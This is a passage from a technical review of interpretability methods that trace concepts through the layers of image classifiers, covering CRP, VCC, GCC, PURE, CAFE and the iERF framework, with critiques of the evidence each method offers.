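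Using a gate for each patch also assumes that the patch where a feature is active is the one that matters. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, show that this assumption often fails in vision transformers because attention moves information between patches. They treat a feature's activation as the output and attribute it to the input patches. One feature that seemed to respond to open mouths also depended on eyes and a nose. Inserting the patches found by attribution into an image restored the feature better than inserting those where it was most active.

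### From one concept to another

These scores connect a concept to the output or to the pixels, but not to another concept. CRAFT comes closest to connecting concepts with each other. When a concept is hard to understand, it takes the 10% of crops that activate the concept most and factorises their activations at an earlier layer, which yields sub-concepts. In a test, 73 people judged whether a crop better matched the sub-concept's group of pictures or the parent's, and about three quarters of their choices favoured the sub-concept. The sub-concepts are therefore coherent, but they are tied to the parent only by occurring in the same crops. A sub-concept might appear in every picture of a parachute and still have no effect on the network's parachute concept. Showing an effect would require treating the later concept's coefficient as the output and attributing it to the earlier layer's concepts.

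## Linking concepts across the layers of convolutional networks

Three methods measure how concepts in one layer affect concepts in another. Concept relevance propagation (CRP) does this for one image, the Visual Concept Connectome (VCC) for a whole class, and Granular Concept Circuits (GCC) for several concepts in the same image. They also use different definitions of a concept and a link, so their graphs of the same network would not match even if every calculation were correct.

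### Sending relevance through one channel

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, treat each channel of a convolutional layer as a concept. Their method extends LRP, whose ordinary maps add up the relevance that arrives through every channel, so the effects of a dog's fur, eyes and snout all end up in one picture. CRP separates them by blocking channels on the way back:

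1. Run the image through the network and store the activations.
2. Choose an output, such as "dog", and set the relevance of every other class to zero.
3. Propagate the relevance back to a chosen layer with the usual LRP rules. Summing over positions gives each channel a score.
4. Keep the relevance of one channel, such as the one for fur, and set the rest to zero.
5. Continue the propagation to the pixels.

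The only change to the LRP rule is a mask m_j, which is 1 for units in the chosen channel and 0 for the others:

R_{i←j} = (z_ij / z_j) · m_j · R_j

Here z_ij is what unit i contributes to the input of unit j, and z_j is the total of these contributions. Repeating steps 4 and 5 for each channel gives one map per concept, and the maps add up to the ordinary LRP map. Keeping two channels in the same layer works like OR, since relevance may pass through either. Keeping one channel in each of two layers works like AND, since relevance must pass through both.

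The sum of a concept's map gives its share of the class score. This share can differ from how important the concept looks on an ordinary heatmap. In Achtibat and colleagues' dog example, fur matters more than the eye, but the eye looks more important on the heatmap because its relevance falls on only a few pixels. In a picture of a northern flicker, a spotted woodpecker, the ordinary heatmap mostly marks the head. CRP finds channels for a red spot and black eyes there, but the most relevant channel detects the dotted texture of the body.

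The same backward pass links channels to each other. The researcher keeps only one channel's relevance and records how much of it reaches each channel in the layer below. In the image classifier VGG-16, one channel responds to animals on branches. For a picture of a bee-eater, this channel's relevance flows mainly to channels for horizontal wood and colourful feathers. Two layers down, relevance from different routes has merged, so separating the routes takes an extra backward pass for each channel in between.

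Relevance also has a sign, which can distinguish channels that activate together. Achtibat and colleagues found a cluster of VGG-16 channels that respond to buttons or keys. On a picture of a remote control, the channels for round buttons count towards "remote control" and the channel for keyboard layouts counts against it. For the class "laptop", the signs are nearly reversed. A dictionary that merged these channels because of their similar activations would lose a distinction the classifier uses.

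To test whether the explanations help people, the researchers trained one VGG-16 to rely on a black border around the image and another to ignore it. They then asked 25 participants per explanation method to judge whether the border had affected a prediction.

| | Recognised that the border mattered | Recognised that it did not |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
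| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

People who saw integrated gradients did little better than chance but were the most confident, at about 77%. CRP users rated their explanations the least clear, even though they used them best. The participants knew about the border beforehand, so this result resembles CRAFT's success with the husky task. It shows that concepts help people check for a simple, known bias, but not that people can find an unknown one.

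### Examples chosen by relevance

A channel's map shows where the channel mattered, but a person still has to work out what it detects. People usually do this by looking at the images that activate the channel most strongly. Achtibat and colleagues instead select images in which the channel is most relevant to a prediction, a procedure they call relevance maximisation.

Selecting example images by activation and by relevance can give different results, because a strongly active channel may have no effect on later layers. Suppose the only unit that reads channel x₁ computes max(0, x₁ − x₂). One image gives x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 6, so the unit outputs 0. Another gives x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, so the unit outputs 2. The first image ranks higher by the activation of x₁, but the second ranks higher by relevance because nothing passes through the unit in the first.

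One VGG-16 channel seems to mean something quite different when classes are ranked by relevance instead of activation. Of the ten classes that activate it most on average, eight are vehicles and the others are bananas and artichokes. The three classes for which it is most relevant are alligator, limousine and crocodile. In the alligator picture where it is most relevant, the channel ranks second in its layer, with 5.1% of the total absolute relevance, compared with 27th and 0.8% in the ambulance picture that activates it most. The channel seems to detect a coarse pattern that the classifier mostly uses to recognise reptile scales, but brightly coloured cars and vegetables activate it more than any reptile does.

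The images selected by activation also depend on whether a researcher ranks them by a channel's total activation or by its highest value at any one position. For another VGG-16 channel, ranking by the total selects sea scenes, while ranking by the highest value selects the legs of long-haired dogs. Ranking by relevance selects sea scenes either way. Across VGG-16, relevance-based image sets depended less on this choice than activation-based sets did. This greater stability isn't direct evidence that relevance-based sets describe a channel more accurately.

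Examples chosen by relevance show only how the classifier uses a channel on the available images. Someone who wants to know what else could trigger the channel, for instance in unfamiliar data, also needs the activation-based examples. Achtibat and colleagues recommend looking at both. The relevance-based set also depends on LRP, so any error in the attribution affects how people interpret the channel.

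### Splitting a neuron by its inputs

A channel that responds to both cars and reptile scales is a poor unit for a concept graph, even when the examples are chosen carefully. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) splits such a neuron using the circuits that feed it. The method collects the images that activate the neuron most, attributes its activation on each image to units in the layer below, and groups the images by those attributions. Each group becomes a "virtual neuron" with its own incoming circuit.

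The InceptionV1 neuron from the first section responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. On cat pictures, most of its input might come from fur and eye detectors, and on car pictures from detectors for metal and headlights. Its activation could be 8 in both cases, but the attributions to the layer below would still distinguish cats from cars. Circuit analysis thus corrects the concept dictionary, which had listed the neuron as a single entry.

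Dreyer and colleagues applied the method to ResNet models trained on ImageNet. They checked the groups by comparing the images with CLIP, a separate model that places images with similar content close together. Their groups separated unlike images better than groups based on neuron activations did.

The split has two limits. CLIP compares how images look, so one concept with several appearances, such as red and green apples, could be divided into two. The later layers also still receive only one number from the neuron. They may distinguish cats from cars with the help of other neurons, but the virtual neurons describe two ways of producing a signal without showing that the network uses that signal in two ways.

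### A concept graph for a whole class

*Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) presents a graph in which each concept is a point in a layer's activation space rather than a single channel. Each link is a number measuring how much one concept contributes to another in a later layer. Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis criticise earlier methods, including CRP, for ignoring superposition. Their method needs a trained network, images of one class and a choice of layers, but no labelled concepts.

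The method first divides each image into segments, working from the last chosen layer back. In that layer, it clusters the activations at different positions, and positions with similar activations form a segment. In the layer before, it clusters again, but only within each of those segments. A segment showing a truck might split into wheels and bodywork, and the wheels might split into smaller patterns in earlier layers.

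The second step finds the concepts. It blacks out everything outside a segment, enlarges the segment to full image size and runs it through the network again. It then averages the activations over all positions and uses k-means to cluster these averages for the segments of all images. Each cluster centre is a concept. Blacking out the surroundings removes context from the activations, but it can also distort them, as in ACE.

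To test a link, the method first finds a direction v for the earlier concept as TCAV does, using the concept's segments and random images. Let a be the earlier layer's activation, F(a) the resulting activation in the later layer, and q the centre of the later concept. For each segment belonging to the later concept, the sensitivity is

S = −∇‖F(a) − q‖ · v

A positive S means that a small step towards the earlier concept brings the later activation closer to the later concept. (The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, but its explanation of positive scores requires one.) The link's weight is the share of segments with a positive S, so 45 out of 50 segments gives a weight of 0.9. The method repeats the test with different random images and discards links that are not statistically significant.

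A VCC weight measures how consistently one concept has a positive effect on another, not how large the effect is. A tiny positive effect in every segment gives a weight of 1, while a large one in only half of the segments gives 0.5. Readers can therefore easily mistake the line thickness in the published graphs for the size of the effect.

Kowal and colleagues checked each step separately:

- **Segments.** Their size grew with the area of the image that units in a layer can respond to, while ACE's segments stayed about the same size. The researchers note that they expected this by design.
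- **Concepts.** For 50 ImageNet classes, they suppressed one randomly chosen concept in each of four layers. Accuracy fell faster than when they suppressed random directions, in two convolutional networks and two transformers.
- **Links.** They averaged the link weights along all paths from a concept to the class, and compared the result with the sum of the class logits for that concept's segments. The two rose together in VGG16 and a vision transformer.

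The evidence for the links is the weakest of these. The main text reports a positive correlation but no coefficient. The comparison adds up logits over segments, so a concept's score also depends on how many segments it has. Most importantly, the comparison tests whole paths to the class, so a graph could pass with several wrong links between hidden concepts. Nobody removed an earlier concept to see whether the later one weakened.

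The graphs still give some evidence of how networks are organised. Kowal and colleagues analysed every layer of three networks, using ten classes. The number of concepts peaked at around 20 about a third of the way through the network and fell to about two at the end, typically the object and its background. In VGG16's graph for "tow truck", concepts for wheels and asphalt combine into a concept for a wheel on the road. A four-layer graph takes about 15 minutes to compute on one graphics processor, and a graph of all layers takes 36 hours.

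In one case they used the graphs to examine why ResNet50 had labelled a tricycle "rickshaw". They cut the picture into segments and compared each with the concepts in the two classes' graphs. The wheel and handlebars were closest to tricycle concepts, but the folding hood and the background were closer to rickshaw concepts from the second layer on. This makes the hood a plausible cause. Confirming it would take an intervention, such as suppressing the hood concept and checking whether the label changed.

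### Several circuits from one picture

Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, return to single neurons but look for groups of them. They use "neuron" to mean a channel in a convolutional network or a hidden unit in a transformer's MLP. Their method starts with the neurons whose activations on a query image are in the top 1% of their values across the dataset. It then works forward from each of these root neurons, layer by layer, adding neurons that pass two tests.

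The neuron sensitivity score measures functional dependence. The method sets the source neuron to zero, records how far each activation in the next layer falls, counts rises as zero and divides each fall by the sum of the falls. If three activations change by −4, −1 and +2, their scores are 0.8, 0.2 and 0. Changes of −0.04, −0.01 and +0.02 would give the same scores, so a source neuron with almost no influence can appear to have a strong link.

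The semantic flow score measures whether two neurons respond to similar things. It takes the images that activate each neuron most and computes the share that both have in common:

S_SF = |top images of source ∩ top images of target| / |top images of source|

If 30 of the source neuron's top 50 images are also among the target neuron's top 50, the semantic score is 0.6. Two neurons are linked only if their sensitivity score is unusually high and, by default, their semantic score is above the average for the target layer. The search continues until no more neurons qualify. For a picture of a scoreboard, the method found 17 circuits, including ones for sky, flags and a clock.

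GCC's semantic test removes links that would be hard to interpret, but it also favours concepts that stay much the same from layer to layer. A circuit from a peacock picture goes from broad blue tones to blue scales and then to blue decorative patterns. VCC's tow-truck graph instead shows two concepts combining into a third. GCC could discard the link between a curve detector and a wheel detector if few of the curve detector's top images contain wheels, even though the link may be essential to detecting wheels.

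For the main test, Kwon and colleagues set the neurons in the discovered circuits to zero and measured the average logit over 100 images. They compared this with zeroing the same number of neurons chosen at random or from outside the circuits.

| Average logit | ResNet50 | ResNet101 | VGG19 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged network | 17.17 | 17.46 | 20.94 | 17.34 |
| Circuit neurons zeroed | 6.41 | 6.18 | 12.93 | 12.95 |
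| Random neurons zeroed | 15.66 | 13.80 | 19.03 | 15.01 |
| Neurons outside the circuits zeroed | 16.12 | 14.58 | 19.93 | 15.88 |

The average drop is 8.6 for circuit neurons, 2.4 for random neurons and 1.6 for neurons outside the circuit. In three transformers, zeroing circuit neurons lowered average accuracy from 73.6% to 39.7%, while zeroing random neurons lowered it by less than one percentage point.

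The experiment supports the claim that the neurons matter to the prediction, which is weaker than Kwon and colleagues' conclusion that the circuits are faithful and complete. It doesn't keep only the circuit and remove the rest, so it cannot show that the circuit is sufficient. Nor does a lower class logit show that the "flags" circuit represents flags. The comparison also favours the circuits, because they start from highly active neurons, and zeroing an active neuron changes more than zeroing a nearly inactive one. Equally active neurons from outside the circuits would be a fairer control.

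They also tested the links in the last block of ResNet50 by removing and restoring them in order of sensitivity score. The links with the highest scores had the largest effects, as expected. However, an older gradient-based method that finds one circuit per task ranked the links slightly better. GCC's advantage is therefore in separating concepts. In a study with 33 people, 70% said its circuits captured more meaningful and diverse concepts than VCC's.

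GCC's error analysis goes further than VCC's because it tests its explanations by intervening on the circuits. ResNet50 mislabelled a picture of a schipperke, a small black dog, as a soccer ball. Zeroing a circuit with soccer-ball features raised the schipperke logit, and so did doubling the activations in a circuit with schipperke features. This is a single example, so it is little evidence about the method in general.

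### What each graph can miss

| | CRP | VCC | GCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Channel | Cluster centre in activation space | Neuron, grouped into circuits |
| Scope | One image | Many images of one class | One image or several, with a circuit for each root neuron |
| What a link measures | Relevance passed backwards | How often the earlier concept pushes towards the later one | Fall in the later neuron after removing the earlier one, with shared top images as a filter |
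| Treatment of negative effects | Keeps them | Counts only how often effects are positive | Discards them |
| Main test | User study and case studies | Suppressing concepts and comparing path strength with logits | Zeroing neurons and links |

How a method treats negative effects matters because circuits work partly through suppression. GCC, for example, would leave out the inhibitory half of InceptionV1's curve circuit. CRP can show inhibition as negative relevance if its LRP rules keep negative contributions.

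These graphs can also miss links when concepts are redundant. In the OR classifier from the first section, neither GCC nor VCC would link whiskers or ears to "cat" when both are present, because removing either one alone changes nothing and the gradient is zero. CRP might link both, depending on how the network builds the OR. A missing link is therefore only weak evidence that two concepts are unconnected.

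### Does CRP need a class and a dictionary?

Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, object that CRP is "logit-dependent and often requires predefined concept dictionaries", so it gives separate views for each class instead of one account of the network. They similarly object that VCC summarises a class but does not trace how the evidence in one image develops.

Kim and colleagues' claim about the class output is true of CRP's usual procedure, but not of everything CRP can do. Step 2 of that procedure starts from a class, and both the ranking of channels and the choice of relevant examples depend on it. The original paper also describes a version that starts from a channel's own activation and propagates it back to the pixels, which shows what activated the channel, regardless of the prediction. The same starting point would give links to earlier channels, although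 Achtibat and colleagues mostly present graphs tied to a class.

Kim and colleagues' graph also depends partly on a class. They measure the links between two layers without using the class score, but they choose which concepts to include based on each concept's contribution to a class logit.

The claim about dictionaries is harder to defend. CRP uses the channels as they are, and its creators present the lack of labelled concepts as an advantage over TCAV. They also say it can work with groups of channels or other directions. Using channels does fix the dictionary in advance in a looser sense, because the architecture sets the list of units. Kowal and colleagues raise a better objection, which is that these units may mix several concepts. PURE addresses that problem after the fact, while a learned dictionary does so before attribution starts.

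### From channels to transformer features

CRP and VCC are now mainly of historical interest, although later methods reuse much of their design. CRP relied on channels that apply the same detector at every position, and on LRP rules for convolutional networks. Vision transformers need additional rules for attention, where activations also determine how much information moves between tokens. AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, provides these rules.

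SAE features have largely replaced channels as the units of analysis. Kim and colleagues describe SAEs as the standard tool for dividing a transformer's activations into concepts. To find the pixels behind an SAE feature, they run AttnLRP from the feature's activation back to the image. This is the class-free version of CRP with a learned feature in place of a channel.

VCC already worked on transformers, but it forms segments by clustering activations by position. Han and colleagues showed that a feature is often active in a different patch from the one that caused it. VCC reduces this problem by running each segment through the network again without its surroundings, but the segment's outline still depends on the original positions. Newer methods avoid outlines by attributing features directly to one another.

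Researchers still study neuron circuits; GCC, for example, also found influential MLP units in transformers. Replacing channels with SAE features can make a concept graph harder to reproduce, because two SAE training runs on the same network can produce different features, and therefore different links, while the network's channels stay fixed.

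## The iERF framework

Kim and colleagues, whose objections to CRP and VCC are described in the previous section, propose an alternative in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*. They aim to join local explanations, concept dictionaries and circuits by building all three from the same unit, which is the activation vector at a single position paired with the pixels that produced it in a given image.

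The group, based at Seoul National University, developed the framework over several papers. *Respect the model* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2024) introduced an attribution method for convolutional networks and outlined how it might extend to concepts and circuits. *Decompose the Model* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2024) used the method in a first concept graph, and in 2025 Han and colleagues turned to SAE features in transformers. The 2026 paper revises this earlier work and presents it as one framework.

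### A vector and its pixels

Kim and colleagues define a pointwise feature vector as the activations of all channels at one position in a convolutional layer. The last layer of ResNet50 has 7 by 7 positions and 2,048 channels, so each image yields 49 vectors of 2,048 values. In a vision transformer, the vector is the token. They prefer vectors to single channels because channels are often polysemantic.

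A hidden vector is a list of numbers, so the framework interprets it through the pixels that influence it. Every unit in a network has a theoretical receptive field, the set of all pixels that could affect it. Deep in the network, this field often covers the whole image. The pixels with a real influence usually form a smaller region, called the effective receptive field. The instance-specific effective receptive field (iERF) scores each pixel in a single image by its contribution to the vector. It is an attribution map for a hidden vector instead of a class score.

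*Respect the model* gives an example of how the three kinds of explanation are supposed to follow from this. To find out what one vector in a picture of a bird encodes, Han, Kim and Kwak looked up the most similar vectors in other pictures, compared their iERFs and chose the label "fluffy bird head". They then traced the vector back to vectors in the layer below, which they labelled "bird head", "beak" and "small animal head".

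### Dividing a vector among its sources

For convolutional networks, the group computes iERFs by sharing ratio decomposition (SRD). A convolution adds up contributions from several positions in the layer below. Write v_j for the resulting vector at position j, before the activation function, and v̂_ij for the part that came from position i. The share of position i is

μ_ij = (v̂_ij · v_j) / ‖v_j‖²

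Suppose two positions contribute (3, 0) and (1, 2), which add up to the target (4, 2). The target's squared length is 4² + 2² = 20. The first position's share is (3×4 + 0×2)/20 = 0.6, and the second's is (1×4 + 2×2)/20 = 0.4. The shares always add up to 1.

The new vector's iERF is the sum of its sources' iERFs, weighted by these shares. If the first source's iERF covers a cat's ear and the second's covers its cheek, the new one is 60% ear and 40% cheek. The process starts at the image, where each pixel is its own iERF. SRD divides a layer's constant term among the positions in proportion to the lengths of their vectors. Under max pooling, it credits each channel to the position that supplied the maximum.

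SRD uses pre-activation values because units that the activation function sets to zero also carry information. Han, Kim and Kwak demonstrated this by recording which units were off, and which inputs max pooling had selected, while a network classified an image. They then fed the network a blank image while imposing the same off units and pooling selections. ResNet50 still predicted the original image's class 56.9% of the time, compared with 74.4% normally. An attribution method that assigns no relevance to inactive units ignores this information.

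SRD is closely related to LRP, because its sharing ratio is a weighted average of the per-channel shares that LRP's basic rule uses separately. In the example, the first position supplies 3/4 of the first channel and none of the second. Weighting each channel by its squared value gives a sharing ratio of 16/20 × 0.75 + 4/20 × 0 = 0.6. Kim and colleagues correctly object that LRP scores channels one by one and gives no standard way to combine them into a score for the whole vector. If two sources have channel scores of (1, −1) and (0.4, 0.4), adding the scores ranks the second source higher, while adding their absolute values ranks the first higher. But the sharing ratio is also only one way to combine channels, and it can hide a position's contribution. If the contributions were (5, 0) and (−1, 2), they would still add up to (4, 2), but the shares would be 1 and 0, so the second position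 would get no credit although it alone supplied the second channel.

A larger consequence is that the shares don't depend on the class. A position has the same iERF for "cat" and "dog", even though its channels may matter very differently to the two classes. For ResNet50, the map for any class is therefore a weighted sum of the same 49 iERFs, and only the weights depend on the class. To get the weights, Kim and colleagues score each position for each class with gradients, as in Grad-CAM, subtract the position's average score over all classes, and set negative results to zero. This calculation uses both gradients and heuristic clean-up, although they describe SRD as relying only on information the model generates, unlike methods that use either.

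### Narrow wins on 752 images

Kim and colleagues compare SRD with 13 other attribution methods on ImageNet-S50, a set of 752 images with outlines of the objects. They produced SRD maps at three resolutions, and the table below gives the best of the three alongside the best of the other methods. The results were already published in *Respect the model*.

| | ResNet50, SRD | ResNet50, best rival | VGG16, SRD | VGG16, best rival |
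|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring point lies on the object | 0.953 | 0.946 | 0.948 | 0.945 |
| Share of attribution inside the object | 0.579 | 0.498 | 0.566 | 0.582 |
| Sparseness | 0.724 | 0.741 | 0.788 | 0.711 |
| Fidelity | 0.142 | 0.135 | 0.206 | 0.199 |
| Change under noise (lower is better) | 0.104 | 0.105 | 0.099 | 0.100 |

SRD leads in eight of the ten comparisons, often by very little. The lead of 0.007 in the first row amounts to about five images out of 752. The fidelity test blacks out 200 random pixels and correlates the drop in the class logit with the attribution assigned to those pixels. Correlations of 0.142 and 0.135 each account for roughly 2% of the variation in the drops.

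The SRD columns also mix results from different maps, and a user has to choose one map. The 28-by-28 map has the best fidelity, but on ResNet50 its change under noise is 0.375, more than three times that of the full-resolution map. The full-resolution map has a fidelity of only 0.082, below Grad-CAM's 0.128.

The clearest lead is in the share of attribution inside the object on ResNet50, and most of that lead comes from the class weights. The full-resolution map scores 0.576 with the subtraction and clipping but 0.507 without them, barely above the best rival's 0.498. The scores in the first two rows of the table are also higher for maps that fall on the object, whether or not the network used it. If a classifier recognised wolves by the snow around them, for example, a faithful map would score badly.

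SRD did better when Kim and colleagues attacked the explanations themselves. In each of 100 image pairs, they slightly changed one image's pixels to make its map resemble the other's, while keeping VGG16's output almost the same. SRD's maps kept more of their original content than those of five other methods, including integrated gradients and a version of LRP. Because all the class weights were set to 1, the test shows that the sharing ratios are hard to manipulate but doesn't cover the class-specific step.

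### Features that fire away from their cause

Han and colleagues showed that, in a vision transformer, the patches where an SAE feature is most active can mislead us about what the feature means.

Kim and colleagues trained an SAE on every layer of CLIP ViT-L/14, a vision transformer that learned to match images with captions. Feature 14 in layer 22 is active on patches that seem to have nothing in common. They traced its activation back to the pixels and found three round objects in one picture, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third, so they named the feature "Three". Another feature, "Despair", is most active on a patch of background floor, but that activation traces back to pixels showing spilled pills.

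Concept-Anchored Feature Explanation (CAFE) starts with several images that activate a feature. For each image, it runs AttnLRP from the token where the feature is most active back to the image patches. The feature is then named after what the highest-scoring patches share.

The class token has no patch of its own, so without a step like this there is no image region to inspect when a feature is active there. In the paper's example, the evidence for one class-token feature came from green areas all over the picture, and the feature was labelled "Green Image".

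Most features respond to image content roughly where they activate. Han and colleagues checked the first 100 features of each layer by hand and flagged those whose most active patches did not match their iERFs. The flagged share peaked at about 14% in layer 22, and before layer 9 they flagged only class-token features. They concede that these judgements are subjective, and the count also depends on whether AttnLRP found the right pixels.

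The main test of CAFE inserts patches into a blank image and measures how strongly the feature activates. It compares inserting patches in order of attribution with inserting them in order of the feature's activation on them. Kim and colleagues report that attribution generally restored the feature faster across the layers, with AttnLRP doing best and integrated gradients close behind. Han and colleagues saw a modest gain even for features that were active in the right place. This is good evidence that activation maps are a poor guide to causes. It is weaker evidence for AttnLRP's maps, because activation was never meant to rank causes and is therefore a weak baseline. The test also shows only which patches are enough to restore a feature on a blank image.

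The test doesn't fully support the names given to the features. Han and colleagues report that "Despair" fires only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face, which makes it an AND gate. But a heatmap that marks both the pills and the face would look much the same if either were enough, as with models A and B in the first section. Painting out the face and the pills one at a time would show whether the feature needs both. Similarly, a heatmap that marks three dogs doesn't prove that a feature fires only for exactly three, which could be tested by adding a fourth dog and checking whether the feature stops firing.

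### Why a floor patch can carry "Despair"

Research on another oddity of vision transformers may explain this. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) reported that large models use redundant patches, such as plain background, to store information about the whole image. The tokens of these patches have unusually long vectors and lose much of their local content.

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, measured how much information such tokens hold. A simple classifier that saw only one long token from DINOv2 named the correct ImageNet class 84.5% of the time, compared with 85.6% for the class token and 73.3% for a token from the centre of the image. In OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, they found fewer than ten neurons that seemed to drive the long vectors. By moving the activations of such neurons, they could make the long vectors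 appear in any patch they chose, or in an extra token outside the image. This suggests that the place where a transformer keeps global information can be quite arbitrary.

Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, found one way for the information to get there. In DINOv2, the affected patches first pay unusually strong attention to the class token, and their vectors grow long a few layers later. Blocking attention from patches to the class token reduced the average length of these vectors from 523 to 124 and changed other patches little. The trends were broadly similar in OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, the type of encoder used for CAFE.

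Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) did not find global content in these tokens. In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, they trained SAEs on the 2.37% of tokens with the highest norms in a small DINOv2 model. The features mostly described texture and background, and deleting the five most active features changed the model's representation by only 0.31%. But they studied one layer of a small model, and the original report concerned large models, so these may not be the same kind of token.

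None of these researchers examined "Three" or "Despair". Ordinary attention also mixes patches without producing long vectors, and could be the whole explanation. One could test this by moving the long vectors into an extra token, as Jiang and colleagues did, and checking whether "Despair" still appears on the floor.

### Concepts linked across layers

For the third part, Kim and colleagues return to ResNet50 and build an "interlayer concept graph", in which the nodes are concepts and the links are attribution scores.

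To find concepts, the framework samples one vector per layer from each of 50,000 images. The chance of picking a vector is proportional to its contribution to the output, because random sampling would fill the dictionary with concepts such as sky and grass. A form of k-means then repeatedly splits clusters in two until there are eight times as many clusters as the layer has channels. Each cluster centre becomes a concept. Finally, a regression with a sparsity penalty represents each vector as a weighted sum of a few centres. One vector can therefore contain several concepts, which ACE's version of k-means did not allow.

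The dictionary covers all classes at once, so classes can share nodes, whereas VCC builds a separate graph for each class. In one graph, the house finch and the junco, two small birds, share concepts for a round head and a bird's torso. An early concept for red contributes to a later "bird chest" concept and is crucial for the finch, although red covers little of the picture. *Decompose the Model*, an earlier paper from the same group, includes a graph of the same two birds in which the closest match to the "round head" concept was a girl's head, and a dictionary made only from bird pictures could not have shown that the concept extends beyond birds.

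To score the link from a parent concept to a child concept in a later layer, they rebuild the earlier layer's activations from its concepts and run the network from there to the later layer. They then measure how well the result lines up with the child:

S = Σ_i u_i · cos(x_i, v)

Here x_i is the resulting vector at position i, v is the child's direction, and u_i is the child's coefficient at that position. If two positions have coefficients of 2 and 0.5 and cosines of 0.9 and 0.4, the alignment score is 2 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 2. Integrated gradients then divides the score among the parents, using a baseline where all their coefficients are zero. Adding up a parent's shares over all positions gives the strength of its link to the child.

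The cosine compares directions and ignores length. If removing a parent shrinks the later vector from (4, 2) to (2, 1), the cosine stays the same even though the signal has halved. Kim and colleagues chose the cosine because differences in activation scale would otherwise distort the scores. The 2024 version used the length of the vector's projection onto the child's direction, which would have halved in this example. Later layers respond to a signal's strength as well as its direction, so a graph based on cosines can miss parents that mainly change a concept's strength.

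### Removing parents to test the links

Kim and colleagues test their links by intervention, using 100 images and five pairs of layers in ResNet50. The work on VCC did not include this step. For deletion, they set the parents' coefficients to zero, starting with the most important, then rerun the network up to the later layer and record the best alignment with the child at any position. For insertion, they start with no parents and add them back in the same order.

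Integrated gradients gave the steepest falls and the fastest rises, ahead of gradient times input, LRP and two other methods. The 2024 version of the test used 20 images, and its only comparison was with a random order. The insertion curves sometimes rose above the normal level because parents that support the child were inserted first and those that suppress it last. The graph can therefore capture suppression, which GCC discards.

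This is the best test of concept links so far in this report, although it starts from the rebuilt activations. In the layers for which Kim and colleagues report the rebuilding error, it ranged from 0.37 to 0.69 of the original vector's length, and the test doesn't measure what the missing part contributes to the child. The test also checks only the order of the parents, not the sizes of the links. Integrated gradients can give the same two link strengths for a child that needs both of its parents and a child that needs only one, as in models A and B.

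Testing the scores also doesn't validate the published graphs, which show only the five most important concepts for each class and three shared ones, out of thousands in each layer. Showing that such a graph is a circuit, in the sense of the first section, would require removing all the other concepts and checking that the model still makes the same prediction.

### A cat read as a boxer, a collie read as a sea slug

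Kim and colleagues use the graph to diagnose two errors. In the first, ResNet50 labels a tiger cat as a boxer dog. The graph contains two main routes. One starts in the lower half of the picture, where concepts for a striped feline face and striped legs feed a "striped feline" concept, which supports both "tiger cat" and "tiger". The other starts in the upper half and runs through boxer concepts to "boxer". Kim and colleagues conclude that the network failed to resolve a conflict between the two routes.

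An ordinary heatmap for each class might also have separated the upper half from the lower. The graph adds the intermediate steps and shows that the striped evidence was present and correctly processed, so the error comes from the competing route. But the iERF study did not test whether removing the boxer concepts would make "tiger cat" win. Kwon and colleagues did run this kind of removal test for GCC.

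The second error comes from a deliberate attack, the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel slightly in whichever direction most helps the attacker. After the attack, a picture of a border collie scores 0.310 for "sea slug" and 0.00084 for "border collie". In the graph, a concept for black and white stripes, which normally belongs to the dog's fur, now supports "sea slug". Early concepts for a wrinkled shape, a rounded black and white ear and white fur combine into a weak "sea-slug wrinkle" concept, which also supports "sea slug". None of the early concepts is wrong in itself, and according to Kim and colleagues, the corruption arises when they combine.

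That would be an interesting finding about how such attacks work, but the evidence is one picture. The dictionary also comes from ordinary images, and an attack can push activations in directions that no ordinary image uses. The concepts would not reconstruct those changes, so the graph would show only the part of the attack that resembles ordinary image features and miss its main effect. A first check would be to measure the reconstruction error on the attacked picture. A stronger check would be to replace the "sea-slug wrinkle" coefficient with its value from the clean picture and see whether the collie prediction returns.

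### How much is unified

All three parts use activation vectors and trace them to pixels, but little else stays the same.

| | Local maps | Concept explanations | Concept graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network tested | ResNet50 and VGG16 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | ResNet50 |
| Dictionary | None | SAE | k-means |
| Attribution rule | Sharing ratios, then Grad-CAM weights | AttnLRP | Integrated gradients |
| Output explained | Class | Activation of one feature | Alignment with a later concept |

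The paper does not apply all three parts of the framework to any single network. It includes concept graphs of a large vision transformer, but only as illustrations, without insertion and deletion tests.

The dictionary changes because the SAEs failed on ResNet50. These are the relative reconstruction errors in the eight blocks that Kim and colleagues report:

| | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
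|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 1.90 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.26 | 1.53 | 1.46 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| k-means | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.51 |

In six of the eight blocks, the SAE's error was above 1, which is the error from replacing every vector with zeros. An error that large suggests a problem with the training and is weak evidence about SAEs in general. The SAEs for CLIP were trained on 500 million patches, while the dictionaries for ResNet50 were trained on 50,000 vectors per layer. The comparison also favoured k-means, because its coefficients came from a regression fitted to each vector, while the SAE's came from its own encoder.

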